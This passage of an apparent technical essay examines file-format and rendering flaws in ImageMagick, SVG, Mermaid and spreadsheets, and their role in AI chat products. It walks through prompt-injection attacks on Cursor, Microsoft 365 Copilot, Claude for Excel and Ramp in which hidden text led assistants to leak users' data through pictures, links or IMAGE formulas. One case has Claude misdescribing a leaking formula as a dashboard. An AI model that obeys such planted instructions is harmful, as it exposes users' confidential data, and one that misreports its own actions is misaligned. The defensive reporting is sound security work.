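Operators who do need conversion can use a settings file, called a policy, to make ImageMagick refuse certain formats and actions. Security researchers have recommended strict policies for years. In 2018 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, published several Ghostscript flaws, and Frans Rosén soon adapted one to run code through ImageMagick. HackerOne's *Vulnerability Deep Dive* quotes Rosén's report, which repeats Ormandy's advice to disable PostScript, EPS, PDF and XPS (Microsoft's counterpart to PDF) because all four can trigger Ghostscript.

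In 2026 the security firm Octagon Networks used its AI tool, pwn.ai, to test the ImageMagick policies that people use. BeyondMachines' *AI Tool Discovers Critical Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in ImageMagick Default Policies* lists ten findings. ImageMagick comes with an "open" policy by default, and stricter ones called "limited" and "secure". Ubuntu's list of blocked formats included PostScript and EPS but left out close variants of EPS that go to the same interpreter, Ghostscript. No policy blocked the PDF module, which also calls Ghostscript. The secure policy forbids ImageMagick from starting outside programs, but this had no effect on Amazon Linux, Red Hat and Fedora systems where Ghostscript was built into ImageMagick.

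These failures resemble those of the LaTeX filters, whose developers had to think of every command that could open a file. ImageMagick's users have to think of every format that could make it run Ghostscript, and many of them don't know that it ever does.

A rule can also fail when it names the right folder. ImageMagick's policy can forbid reading from a folder, but it checked the filename as the attacker wrote it, before the operating system worked out which file the name referred to. A roundabout path to a forbidden file therefore got past the rule, even under the secure policy. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25965* (2026) dates this flaw to February. ImageMagick's developers have since blocked such reads, and the advisory gives administrators a further step to block writes.

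The fixes for the flaws Octagon Networks found were uneven. ImageMagick 6.9.13-34 fixed a flaw that had no CVE identifier to draw attention to it, and many long-term-support Linux distributions had not adopted the fix when BeyondMachines wrote its summary.

In November 2026 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warned about ImageMagick's defaults under the name ImageTragick2, after a set of ImageMagick flaws from 2016. OpenNET's *Атаки на приложения, использующие ImageMagick в конфигурации по умолчанию* (2026) explains that the problem comes from the default configuration, not a bug in the code. ImageMagick's developers had fixed about a hundred vulnerabilities in the previous two months, but installing those updates doesn't solve it. Administrators have to change the policy so that it permits only the formats they need, or at least blocks the handlers for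 PostScript, EPS, PDF and ImageMagick's two scripting formats. The warning also covers AI tools that call ImageMagick while working on images. Blocking PDF stops ImageMagick from making thumbnails of ordinary PDFs, which may be why so many distributions leave the format enabled.

Ruby on Rails, a framework that many websites run on, was one of the applications CERT/CC confirmed as affected. The Hacker News' *Critical Rails Flaw Lets Attackers Write Server Files via Crafted ImageMagick Uploads* (2026) describes a case where the hidden interpreter was for ImageMagick's own scripting language, MSL, rather than Ghostscript. MSL scripts can read and write files, and an uploaded SVG drawing could lead ImageMagick to run one. Because Rails inspects each image as it arrives, the upload alone was enough, even if no visitor requested a thumbnail.

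Rails rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10. It affected only sites that used ImageMagick, accepted files from strangers, and had an ImageMagick policy that did not block the handlers involved. The policies in Debian and Ubuntu did not block them. Rails 8.1.4.1 and 8.0.5.2 fixed the flaw by adding a stricter policy, which applies by default to every ImageMagick command that a site runs through its usual Ruby library. Release series older than 8.0 will not get a fix.

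### Code in a converter's output

In 2026, ImageMagick's PostScript output also turned out to be dangerous. A PostScript file normally begins with a header, a few lines that describe the document. Interpreters skip most header lines because they are comments. Text copied into a comment is harmless only if it stays there. ImageMagick copied text from the input file into the header without checking it, so an attacker could use a crafted input file to put PostScript code in the output file. The code would run when a printer or a viewer such as Ghostscript opened that file.

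The Julia programming language's security advisory *JLSEC-2026-947* rates the severity of this flaw, CVE-2026-25797, at 5.3 out of 10. A similar flaw in ImageMagick's HTML output let an attacker insert arbitrary HTML. ImageMagick fixed both in versions 7.1.2-15 and 6.9.13-40.

The moderate score makes sense for one computer, since nothing happens until something opens the output, and SAFER may then limit the code. The risk is greater in a chain of automated steps. An agent might convert a customer's picture and forward the result to a colleague's print queue, and the colleague would then receive a stranger's code in a file from a trusted agent. A check on the customer's original might find nothing, because the dangerous text was not yet part of a PostScript program. Updating ImageMagick prevents new cases but does not clean the PostScript files that an older version has already written.

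## SVG images and diagrams drawn from text

The SVG drawings that endangered Rails sites went through ImageMagick, but most SVG files end up in a web browser, and browsers run JavaScript.

SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) describes a picture as a list of shapes instead of a grid of coloured dots, so a company logo stays sharp at any size. An SVG file is XML, a notation in which named tags mark each piece of content. Between its opening and closing `svg` tags, a file might contain these lines:

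```
<circle cx="30" cy="30" r="20" fill="green"/>
<text id="answer" x="65" y="35">?</text>
<script>
  document.getElementById("answer").textContent = 6 * 7;
</script>
```

The first two lines draw a green circle and a question mark. The script multiplies 6 by 7 and replaces the question mark with the result. Someone who opens the file directly in a browser sees the circle and 42. The question mark remains when a web page displays the file as an ordinary picture, because the browser does not run the script.

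SVG files can contain active content that is less obvious than a `script` tag. Any shape can have an event handler, which is JavaScript that the browser runs when something happens, such as a click or the end of loading. Shapes can also act as links, and a drawing can load pictures from other web addresses or contain blocks of HTML. A filter that removes only `script` tags leaves all of these in place.

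### When the browser runs the script

Web pages normally display pictures with HTML's `img` tag. When a browser loads an SVG file this way, it draws the shapes but does not run scripts or event handlers, follow links, or fetch other files named in the drawing. A page can therefore show a stranger's SVG, like a stranger's photograph, without giving the stranger any control over the page.

A page can also include a drawing inline, with the SVG code in the page's own HTML, so that, for example, an icon can change colour under the mouse. The browser then treats the drawing, including any active content, as part of the page. Third, someone can open the drawing at its own address, perhaps by right-clicking a picture and opening it in a new tab. The browser then treats the file as a separate document and runs its scripts as it would for any web page.

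In the last two cases, the script gets the rights of the website that delivered it. Browsers normally prevent a script from one site from reading a user's data on another. But if a company's chat site delivers a stranger's drawing, the browser treats any script in it as the company's own. This is called cross-site scripting (XSS), and it lets the stranger's script read whatever the viewer can read on that site and send requests in the viewer's name.

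The browser uses a label that the server sends with each file, such as `image/png` or `image/svg+xml`, to decide whether the file is an SVG drawing. A site that accepts uploads can protect its users by never sending the SVG label with a stranger's file, but this rule has proved hard to apply everywhere.

### Filters that compute

SVG can also compute without scripts by using filters, which are effects, such as blurring, that a browser applies to something it has already drawn. In *SVG clickjacking* (lyra.horse, 2025), the security researcher Lyra Rebane uses white pixels as 1 and black pixels as 0. Multiplying two pixels gives their logical AND, and their difference is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Rebane built every basic logic gate this way and combined several into a working adder. Filters cannot repeat a step, so Rebane calls it questionable whether they are Turing-complete.

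The technique could be used in attacks because browsers let a page apply filters to another website displayed in a frame. An attacker's page could disguise the other site, detect which of its buttons or messages were visible, and lead the user through several clicks. Google paid Rebane $3,133.70 for demonstrating the attack on Google Docs. The filter cannot send the pixels anywhere, so Rebane suggested having it draw a QR code containing the data for the user to scan.

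Safari already refused to apply filters to frames from other sites. According to *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), Chrome's developers planned in April 2026 to do the same from version 149, while Firefox's developers were still considering it. The attacker must control a web page, so the attack adds little to the risk of an SVG file that arrives by email. It does show that a format can still be used for computation after every script is removed.

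### Drawings in ChatGPT

A chat program receives a language model's reply as text and determines how to display it. If a user asks for a logo, the reply may contain SVG code, which the program can either show as code or draw as an image.

ChatGPT drew SVG images directly in the chat. GCVE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), a public record of the flaw, covers ChatGPT up to 30 March 2025 and gives a safer alternative, showing the SVG as text in a code block. According to Cyber Security News, the image appeared when somebody reopened a chat or visited it through a public link. An attacker could therefore prepare a chat containing a chosen image and send other people the link. They only had to open the link, which led to the real ChatGPT site.

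Published accounts differ on how much harm this allowed. GCVE's record describes HTML injection, in which an outsider gets markup of their choice into a page, enough to show a convincing false message or a misleading link. Cyber Security News describes stored XSS, which would also let an outsider's script run each time someone viewed the chat. BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability in ChatGPT allowed for malicious SVG that is sent to victims* also uses that term, but puts phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or other secrets) first among the harms. The phishing risk is better supported than the risk of scripts running. The researcher who reported the flaw, known as zer0dac, also presented it as a way to phish people.

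The record lists a severity of 6.5 out of 10, and CISA noted no exploitation when it reviewed the flaw on 19 May 2025. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's servers, so users had no update to install. The record gives a last affected date but does not describe a fix.

### Open WebUI's chat window

Open WebUI is a chat program that organisations run on their own servers to give staff access to AI models, documents and tools. Its chat window also displayed SVG code in replies as images.

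Jakub Żoczek of the security firm Securitum asked a model in Open WebUI to draw a green circle. Users can edit a drawing's code in the chat, so Żoczek added an HTML element with an event handler after the drawing's closing tag. When Żoczek saved the edit, Open WebUI put the whole text into the page and the handler ran. The test only displayed a message box, but an attacker could have shared the chat with an administrator and run a script with the administrator's rights. Version 0.6.31 fixed the flaw, which GCVE's *GHSA-R29H-37FJ-X2W6* (2026) records as CVE-2026-45346.

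The added element was outside the drawing, so a check for scripts between the opening and closing `svg` tags would have found only a green circle. A program that followed Sassaman and colleagues' rule of checking the whole input before acting on any of it would have caught the element.

### Four kinds of profile picture

Open WebUI had a longer series of flaws in its profile pictures. It can store a picture as a `data:` address, which contains the image and a label for its type. When someone requested the picture, the server decoded it and sent it with the uploader's label. An uploader could therefore use the SVG label to make Open WebUI serve a drawing containing a script as one of its own documents.

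The chat window displayed these pictures with `img` tags, so the scripts did not run there. They ran only when a logged-in user opened the picture's URL directly, perhaps out of curiosity or by clicking a link the attacker had pasted into a chat.

Open WebUI's developers responded in February 2026 by adding a check that accepted PNG, JPEG, GIF and WebP pictures and rejected SVG. GCVE's *GHSA-6GH2-Q7CP-9QF6* (2026) states that they added it to every form that accepted a profile picture, but the forms it lists are all for user accounts. Pictures could also be set for AI models that users configured and for chat channels' webhooks, which are addresses that let other programs post messages. GCVE's *GHSA-3856-3VXQ-M6FC* (2026) covers the webhook pictures, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-54013* (2026) covers the model pictures.

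Open WebUI also took in pictures without the user filling in a form. When someone signed in through an account with another company, it downloaded that account's picture, guessed the file type from the ending of the picture's address, and saved the result directly. According to GitLab's *GHSA-3wgj-c2hg-vm6q* (2026), this route bypassed the check. The flaw received its CVE number in July, in OSV's *CVE-2026-56398* (2026).

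| Whose picture | How an SVG got through | Identifier | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| a user's own upload | the server accepted any declared type | CVE-2026-45299 | 0.8.0 |
| a webhook's | the form had no check | CVE-2026-45314 | 0.9.3 |
| a user's, copied from another account | the server saved it without using a form | CVE-2026-56398 | 0.9.5 |
| an AI model's | the form had no check | CVE-2026-54013 | 0.9.6 |

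The LaTeX filters failed because they missed dangerous commands. Open WebUI's check was sound, and the February version would have rejected all of these drawings. But the developers had attached it to individual forms, so it covered a picture only if the programmer of that route had called it. They fixed only the route named in each report, and the others stayed open until somebody reported them too. The advisory on model pictures came out on 17 June 2026, four months after the developers had added the check for users.

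The server's code for sending pictures out had the same problem. Users, webhooks and models each had their own code for this, and by June only the code for users' pictures refused to send anything except the permitted types. GitLab recommends checking pictures both when they come in and when they go out, so that a drawing that gets past the first check still does no harm.

A strict content security policy, enabled by default, would probably have stopped the scripts, whichever of the four routes the drawings had taken into the database. A server can send such a policy with each response to control which scripts the browser may run and which sites it may load material from. Open WebUI could send these policies, but only if an administrator had switched them on.

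### What account takeover meant

The advisories on profile pictures warn of account takeover. After a user logs in, Open WebUI stores a token in the browser, which sends it with later requests to prove who is making them. Any script that runs on the site can read the token and send it to an attacker, who can then act as that user without knowing the password, for example by reading private chats or changing the password. With an administrator's token, the attacker can also give their own account administrator rights.

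Administrators and some other users can create tools, which are programs that Open WebUI runs for its models. According to VPN Central's *Open WebUI patches SVG profile image flaw*, a script that runs while such a user is logged in could create a tool of the attacker's choice. Opening a picture in a browser could therefore let an attacker run code on the server.

An attacker first had to get a picture into the system, which in most of these cases required an account on the same server. That limits the danger to insiders and people with stolen logins, but it does not make the attack difficult, because every approved user in a standard installation could create a model and give it a picture. The advisories describe researchers' demonstrations and list no victims.

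None of these picture flaws required a language model to misbehave. However, the security firm Aikido found the webhook flaw with an automated AI tester, then confirmed it by hand.

### Mermaid diagrams

Few people write SVG by hand. Mermaid is a simpler language for diagrams, and a JavaScript library of the same name turns its text into SVG. These three lines produce three boxes joined by arrows:

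```
graph LR
  Draft --> Review
  Review --> Publish
```

Language models write Mermaid's diagram notation easily, and many chat programs draw the diagram as soon as the notation appears in a reply. Mermaid is hardly a programming language, since an author can draw a loop in a flowchart but cannot make Mermaid run one. But a box in a diagram can carry a link, and its label can contain HTML, including a picture from another website.

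Mermaid has a security setting that limits these features, but Open WebUI had set it to "loose" and inserted the finished SVG straight into its own page. As Miggo's *CVE-2026-54011* describes, when a user opened a text file in Open WebUI's preview panel and clicked a box in the diagram, the box's link ran a script with that user's rights on the site. Miggo recommends Mermaid's "strict" setting, which cleans the diagram before the page displays it. *CVE-2026-54011 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists Open WebUI versions before 0.9.6 as affected.

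### Leaks through pictures

An attacker can get data out of a chat program without a script, because a picture's address can carry private text to an outside server, as with the spreadsheet formula that fetches a picture.

*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) describes how Roman Samoilenko used this technique against ChatGPT. ChatGPT displayed pictures in its replies when the model wrote their addresses in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting. Samoilenko had a web page add instructions to any text that visitors copied from it. A visitor who pasted the text into ChatGPT also pasted the instructions, which told the model to include a picture with data from the chat in its address. The picture was one pixel wide, so the visitor was unlikely to notice it. OpenAI started to mitigate the problem in December 2023, eight months after Willison's post.

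### Cursor

In 2025 the same kind of leak appeared in Mermaid diagrams drawn by the chat panel of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Cursor IDE*, published on Embrace The Red by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes two demonstrations of the leak.

Rehberger wrote a short C program that prints a greeting and put instructions for the model in a comment at the top. Compilers ignore comments, but language models read them along with the code. When Rehberger asked Cursor to explain the file, the model followed the instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection. It gathered what Cursor had stored about the user and wrote a diagram with a picture in one of the boxes. The picture's address pointed to Rehberger's server and ended with the stored information. When Cursor drew the diagram, it requested the picture and sent the information to the server. In the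 other demonstration, the model searched the project for secret keys and leaked them.

The user had only asked for an explanation of a file, and Cursor contacted the outside server without asking for permission. Rehberger also points out that the diagram appeared all at once, so the user had no chance to notice a long, suspicious address forming in the reply.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 30 June 2025. Cursor had resolved it by 7 July and released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July. CVELogic's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025) lists severity scores of 4.4 and 7.5 for the flaw, CVE-2025-54132. The lower score assumes that the attack is difficult and that the attacker already has high-level access. The difficulty is debatable, because a planted instruction does not always work, but the assumption about access does not fit a demonstration that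 needed only a comment in a file.

The fix was incomplete. Version 1.6 and earlier still had other ways to load a picture, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-61589 Detail*, published on 3 October 2025. People who had updated in July were therefore still exposed. Version 1.7 closed these remaining routes.

Microsoft's Visual Studio editor was affected as well as Cursor. On 14 October 2025 Microsoft issued updates that included a corrected version of Mermaid, according to RedGem's *GitHub CVE-2025-54132* (2025). Tenable's *Security Updates for Microsoft Visual Studio Products 17.14.17 (October 2025)* lists the same CVE, although the CVE record describes a flaw in Cursor. A developer who checked only for Visual Studio advisories would have had little reason to notice the first record in August.

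### Microsoft 365 Copilot

In October 2025, the security researcher Adam Logue published an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's documents and search its email. The attack used a diagram that carried a link instead of a picture. BeyondMachines' *Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability enables data theft through malicious Mermaid diagrams* (2025) describes the steps.

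Logue prepared an Excel workbook with plausible financial figures on its first sheet. The sheet also contained an instruction, in white text on the white background, for Copilot to look at the second sheet before summarising anything. The second sheet contained more white text, with instructions to do a different task instead of summarising. A person looking at the workbook would not have noticed the white text, but Copilot received it along with the figures.

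When a user asked for a summary, Copilot followed the hidden instructions, searched the user's recent emails, and encoded what it found as digits and letters that a casual reader would not recognise. It then told the user that the document contained sensitive information and displayed a Mermaid diagram that looked like a login button with a padlock. The button linked to Logue's server, and the link's address contained the encoded emails.

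No data left the company until the user clicked the diagram, which then turned into a small window showing whatever Logue's server sent back. Logue had the server send a picture of Microsoft's real login screen, and the window vanished from the chat after a few seconds.

This flaw gave the user one more chance to stop the leak than Cursor's did. That chance helped less than it might seem, because the login request came from the company's own assistant and seemed to explain why the summary was missing. Reading the link's address would not have helped much either, because the emails in it were encoded.

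According to Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025), Logue reported the flaw on 15 August 2025, and by September Microsoft had removed links from the diagrams to fix it. BeyondMachines suspects that the fix does not cover every variant but offers no evidence. Removing links blocks one way for data to leak, but it does not stop Copilot from following instructions written in white text in a spreadsheet.

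### When the approved sites can be used

Blocking every outside picture would spoil many useful replies, so some chat programs allow pictures only from a list of approved sites. Microsoft 365 Copilot had such a list, and in June 2026 the security firm Varonis published a way around it called SearchLeak.

The attack began with a link that opened Copilot's search page with the attacker's instructions already filled in as the query. The instructions were to find an email and put its title into the address of a picture. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, that address was at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was on the approved list. Bing can search for a picture at any address the user supplies, so its servers requested one from the attacker's site and sent the email's title in the request. The user's browser contacted only Bing, as the policy allowed.

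Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) notes that Varonis called it critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because the user had to click a link. An approved list of sites can't reliably prevent leaks if even one of them will fetch an address on request, because that site can pass data to an outsider.

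Rehberger found another way to get data out of Copilot, through a preview that displayed HTML written by the model. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* reports that Microsoft has since patched this too, as CVE-2026-24299. Samoilenko's picture, Cursor's diagram, Logue's button and the HTML preview were separate features, and each needed its own fix.

Developers of a chat program can avoid much of this by showing SVG and Mermaid as code, but users then lose the drawings they want. They can also convert each drawing to a PNG on the server, which leaves no links or scripts for the browser. The converter then has to open the untrusted SVG, so it needs limits on the files and web addresses it can reach. In the Rails flaw, an uploaded SVG became dangerous during this conversion.

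## Spreadsheet formulas

Logue's attack on Copilot began with hidden text in an Excel workbook, but it sent the emails out through a diagram in the chat. A workbook can also send data out by itself, because some formulas contact websites. In tests in 2025 and 2026, AI assistants in two spreadsheet products wrote such formulas after reading instructions that researchers had hidden in a table.

### Formulas as a programming language

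A spreadsheet program recalculates a formula whenever a cell named in it changes. Microsoft Research, which has worked with the Excel team on the formula language, calls Excel the world's most widely used programming language. It estimates that about ten times as many people write Excel formulas as write C, C++, C#, Java and Python combined.

For decades, users could not define new functions in the spreadsheet formula language, as they can with TeX macros. A formula therefore could not repeat a step as often as its input required, and even reversing a piece of text took a separate language, such as Visual Basic.

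In December 2020, Microsoft announced LAMBDA, a function that removed this limit. LAMBDA turns a formula into a new function, which the user can save under a name. If a user saves `=LAMBDA(X, Y, SQRT(X*X+Y*Y))` as PYTHAGORAS, for example, `=PYTHAGORAS(3,4)` gives 5. The new function can also call itself, which is called recursion. Microsoft Research states that with LAMBDA "Excel has become Turing-complete".

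My Online Training Hub's *Recursive LAMBDA Functions* includes a short recursive formula, which works once the user has saved it as FACTORIAL:

```
=LAMBDA(n, IF(n<2, 1, n*FACTORIAL(n-1)))
```

It multiplies a whole number by every smaller one down to 1. If n is below 2, the answer is 1. Otherwise the answer is n times the factorial of the next number down. Typing `=FACTORIAL(4)` into a cell leads to four calls:

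| Call | Is n below 2? | What Excel has to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTORIAL(4) | no | 4 × FACTORIAL(3) | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| FACTORIAL(3) | no | 3 × FACTORIAL(2) | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| FACTORIAL(2) | no | 2 × FACTORIAL(1) | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| FACTORIAL(1) | yes | 1 | 1 |

Excel goes down the table until it reaches a call it can evaluate immediately, then fills in the results from the bottom up, and the cell shows 24.

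Before Excel added LAMBDA, Felienne Hermans built a Turing machine, the simple model computer in Turing's proof, out of ordinary formulas. Microsoft Research doesn't count this as proof of Turing-completeness, because each step took up a new row and a sheet has a limited number of rows.

Excel also limits recursion. According to Microsoft's *LAMBDA function*, a formula that makes too many recursive calls can return a `#NUM!` error. Microsoft later raised the limit to 16 times its original value. In August 2025, another user in tboulden's (2021) forum thread *LAMBDA* gave a formula for the limit, which works out to 8,190 nested calls for a function with one input, such as FACTORIAL. Like the memory limit on a TeX engine, this limit is set by the interpreter, not the language.

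The limit also stops a runaway formula with an error. LAMBDA made formulas much harder to analyse in principle, but it gave them no new capabilities. Neither attack on the AI products needed it, since each used a single function that fetches a picture.

### Functions that contact the web

The IMAGE function displays the picture at a given web address. As with Samoilenko's picture in ChatGPT, requesting the picture sends any data in the address to whoever runs the server, even if no picture comes back.

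PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* (May 2026) lists the functions that an attacker could use in this way. PromptArmor is a security firm that sells monitoring of the AI products its customers use. The table combines its list with Google's and Microsoft's documentation:

| Function | Program | What it contacts | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMAGE | Excel, Google Sheets | the server that holds a picture | when the formula enters the cell, unless the program blocks it |
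| WEBSERVICE | Excel | any web address | when Excel calculates the cell |
| IMPORTDATA, IMPORTHTML, IMPORTXML | Google Sheets | a file or page at any web address | on entry, then every hour while the spreadsheet is open |
| HYPERLINK | Excel, Google Sheets | the linked address | only when somebody clicks |
| DDE | Excel | another program on the same computer | off by default for programs that are not already running |

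According to Google's *Learn more about Import functions*, these functions update every hour even if nobody edits the sheet. A spreadsheet left open in a browser tab therefore keeps contacting the server. Overwriting a cell with the same formula also repeats the request, but reloading the page does not.

Google Sheets shows a warning banner the first time somebody adds IMAGE or one of the import functions to a spreadsheet, and blocks the requests until an editor clicks "Allow access". After that, no collaborator sees the banner again, and the only way to withdraw permission is to restore an earlier version of the file. An editor who allows a harmless exchange-rate import therefore also allows any import or IMAGE formula added later.

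Excel instead mostly checks files when they open. Microsoft's *Block or unblock external content in Office documents* warns that a picture in a workbook can act as a "web beacon", sending information back to its server when somebody opens the file. By default, Excel asks before it connects to outside data. It skips these checks for files in folders that the user has marked as trusted. If the user's settings block a picture, the cell shows the error `#BLOCKED!`, according to Microsoft's *IMAGE function*.

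### Formulas in CSV files

The .csv format has no way to mark a cell as a formula, so spreadsheet programs usually treat an entry that begins with an equals sign as a formula, as if the user had typed it in. The format's specification nevertheless describes CSV files as "passive text data that should not pose any risks".

cur.at's *The Absurdly Underestimated Dangers of CSV Injection* (2017) explains how this guess could be used in an attack. Many business applications let ordinary users type in text, such as a description of the work they did, and let an administrator export everybody's entries as a CSV file. A user who can see only their own entries could type in a formula. It would run later on the administrator's computer, beside everyone else's data. The post credits an article from 2014 with describing some of these attacks earlier.

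In Excel, such a formula could start another program through DDE (Dynamic Data Exchange), an old Microsoft technology for passing data between applications. The post's demonstration opened the calculator, but an attacker could have installed something harmful. Excel first warned users to continue only if they trusted the source of the workbook, but an administrator would naturally trust a file exported from the company's own system. Willison (2017), who linked to the post, expected most people to ignore the warning.

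In Google Sheets, a formula could not start programs, but IMPORTXML could send the contents of neighbouring cells to an outside server, without any warning at the time. A formula can also read other spreadsheets that the user can open if it contains their IDs, so one in a timesheet export might have reached a wage list. Similar leaks worked in Excel, and according to the post, police had already used Excel files as beacons to track criminals.

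These attacks show what formulas could do, but the post names no victims. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Formula Elements in a CSV File* lists 440 vulnerabilities of this kind, which suggests the mistake is common in software that exports data. One was in osTicket, a customer support system much like the post's example.

### Who should fix a CSV file

Developers disagreed about whether the fault lay with the program that writes the file or the one that opens it.

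The obvious fix when writing a file is to put a harmless character in front of any entry that looks like a formula, so that the spreadsheet program reads it as text. cur.at recommends a tab, which does not show on screen. OWASP's *CSV Injection* recommends a single quotation mark instead, and says that a cell should never begin with a tab, a carriage return, =, +, - or @. OWASP also warns that checking the start of a user's entry is not enough, because a comma or quotation mark inside the entry can start a new cell.

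Any such prefix changes the data. Negative numbers begin with a minus sign, so an export that adds the prefix carelessly would turn every refund into text, which the spreadsheet leaves out of its totals. Other programs that read the file would also receive the extra characters. The exporter's developer therefore needs to know what program will open the file, but usually doesn't.

Google's *CSV formula injection* puts the responsibility on the program that opens the file. Google does not treat formulas in its products' CSV exports as a security bug, because only some programs calculate them. The argument is sound for the format itself, but it also makes Google Sheets responsible, since Sheets is one of those programs. Google later added the banner, which existed by March 2024, when Mark.S (2024) answered a question about it on a user forum in *Warning message in Google Sheets*.

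Microsoft turned off DDE in Word in December 2017 (Microsoft, 2017) and gave administrators settings to restrict it in Excel the following month. In August 2019 it stopped DDE from starting programs by default in Excel for Office 365, and in January 2022 it extended this to all supported versions of Excel. The most serious of the CSV attacks therefore stopped working on updated computers with default settings a little over four years after cur.at's post. The leaks were harder to remove because functions such as IMPORTXML are meant to fetch data from the web.

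An AI agent that copies customers' comments into a CSV file has to choose between unsafe cells and altered data, as those exporting applications do. It can avoid the choice by writing an Excel workbook (.xlsx), which records whether each cell holds text or a formula. The tool that writes the workbook still has to record the comments as text.

### Claude for Excel

An agent can also edit a workbook while the user has it open. The Claude for Excel add-in puts Anthropic's Claude models in a panel beside the sheet, where they read and change cells on request. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes a leak that the firm demonstrated on 18 November 2025, while the product was in private testing.

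The researchers played a user who had built a financial model with revenue, costs and projections in a new workbook. To compare the company with its industry, the user copied a table of growth statistics from an outside source into a second sheet. The table contained instructions in blue text on a blue background, hidden the same way as the white text in Logue's workbook.

The hidden text disguised its request to steal data as instructions for a private tool that drew pictures of spreadsheet data. Claude could supposedly use the tool by inserting an IMAGE formula with a certain address, which belonged to the attacker. If the user asked for a visualization, Claude was to summarise the workbook and add the summary to the end of the address.

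The user then asked Claude to summarise the model against the industry data and create a visualization. The hidden text looked to Claude like directions for carrying out this request. Before editing the sheet, Claude asked the user for permission to set a cell range. The prompt was headed "Add visualization" and did not show the formula. The user had just asked for a visualization and had no reason to refuse.

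Claude then put a summary of the company's figures into the address and wrote the formula into cell A57. Excel requested the picture, and the attacker's server recorded an address containing revenue projections, cash flow growth and operating margins. The server returned a white picture one pixel wide. Claude told the user that it had inserted a professional dashboard.

Excel's own warnings did not appear because the user had created the workbook on their own computer, as people building financial models usually do. PromptArmor lists four other situations in which the warnings do not appear: the user has marked the file as trusted, has marked its folder as trusted, has already approved such content during the session, or has turned the warnings off permanently. Excel's checks mainly protect people from workbooks that strangers send them, but in this case the stranger's text entered the user's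 own workbook.

In some of the tests, Claude looked at the cell before the picture had loaded, concluded that something had gone wrong, and replaced the formula with a normal chart. The request had already gone out by then, so the user was left with a useful chart and no trace of the leak.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic knew of this risk before the test. *Claude for Excel*, Anthropic's help page from the product's preview stage, warned that its own testing had found cases where Claude could be manipulated into leaking sensitive information through formulas. It also said users could approve every action, and it listed IMAGE as a risky function. In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user approved the action but could not see what it was.

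By 24 November, when PromptArmor tested the public version, Anthropic had added a warning for edits that could contact outside servers. PromptArmor called this a great step but found two gaps. The warning did not always appear, and the researchers suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. The warning also left out invisible Unicode characters, so the user might not see part of an address.

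Anthropic had also made a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the default. PromptArmor found it much more resistant to the hidden instructions, though not immune. Users could still choose the older Sonnet 4.5, which followed the instructions as before.

PromptArmor's later account, published with its report on Ramp in 2026, describes a red warning that displays the full formula. It does not address the two gaps, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has closed them.

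The 2026 version of Anthropic's help page *Use Claude for Excel* says that a confirmation pop-up appears for each of the listed functions, and the list is longer than before. The page still advises people to use the product only with trusted spreadsheets and to avoid downloaded templates, vendor files and data imports. But it also suggests asking Claude to extract line items from an invoice PDF and to map imported CSV data to the user's standard format. Invoices usually come from outside the company, so a user who followed the advice strictly would have to give up some of the suggested uses.

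### Ramp's Sheets AI

Ramp, a finance software company, offers a web spreadsheet with a built-in AI agent. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes almost the same attack on this product. The user imported a table of industry statistics, this time containing white text on a white background, and asked the agent to compare it with a confidential financial model. The agent put the confidential figures into the address of an IMAGE formula, and the spreadsheet contacted the attacker's server.

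Claude for Excel had at least asked for permission. Ramp's agent could edit the spreadsheet without asking, so the user only had to make an ordinary request for the leak to happen.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 19 February 2026 and followed up on 27 February and 13 March. Ramp confirmed receipt on 14 March and explained that the report had arrived while the company was moving between two programmes for handling such reports. On 16 March, 25 days after the first message, Ramp told PromptArmor that it had resolved the issue at about noon that day. PromptArmor does not explain how Ramp fixed the flaw, so users can't tell whether the agent now asks for permission before writing such formulas, refuses to write them, or does something else.

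PromptArmor benefits commercially from reports like these, and its page on Ramp advertises its monitoring service. But the vendors' responses support its findings. Ramp confirmed in writing that it had fixed an issue, and Anthropic acknowledged leaks through formulas and changed its warning. PromptArmor showed that each attack was possible, but neither its reports nor the vendors' responses show how often the attacks work, and it reported no victims.

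### What an approval prompt covers

The two products and the spreadsheet programs themselves ask for approval in different ways. PromptArmor's May 2026 overview adds a third AI product, GPT for Excel and Sheets:

| Product or check | What the user sees | What one approval covers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Excel, private test phase | "Add visualization" and a request to set a cell range | the edit |
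| Claude for Excel, after the change | a red warning with the formula | the edit |
| Ramp's Sheets AI, before the fix | nothing | no approval needed |
| GPT for Excel and Sheets | a request to edit the spreadsheet | later edits in the same session too |
| Google Sheets' banner | a notice that the spreadsheet will exchange data with outsiders | later formulas in the same spreadsheet too |

An approval is informed only if the user can see where the request will go and what data it will carry. Claude's first prompt showed neither. Google's banner shows that data will leave the spreadsheet, but it appears only once. Claude's later warning is an improvement because it shows the formula, but the user still has to recognise their own figures in a long address. Users who asked for a picture may well expect its address to be long.

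Excel's old DDE warning had a similar weakness. Administrators had to decide whether they trusted a file from their own system, and they did. Claude's first prompt was a request for permission to add the visualization that the user had asked for. In both cases, people could honestly answer yes without knowing whether the formula was safe.

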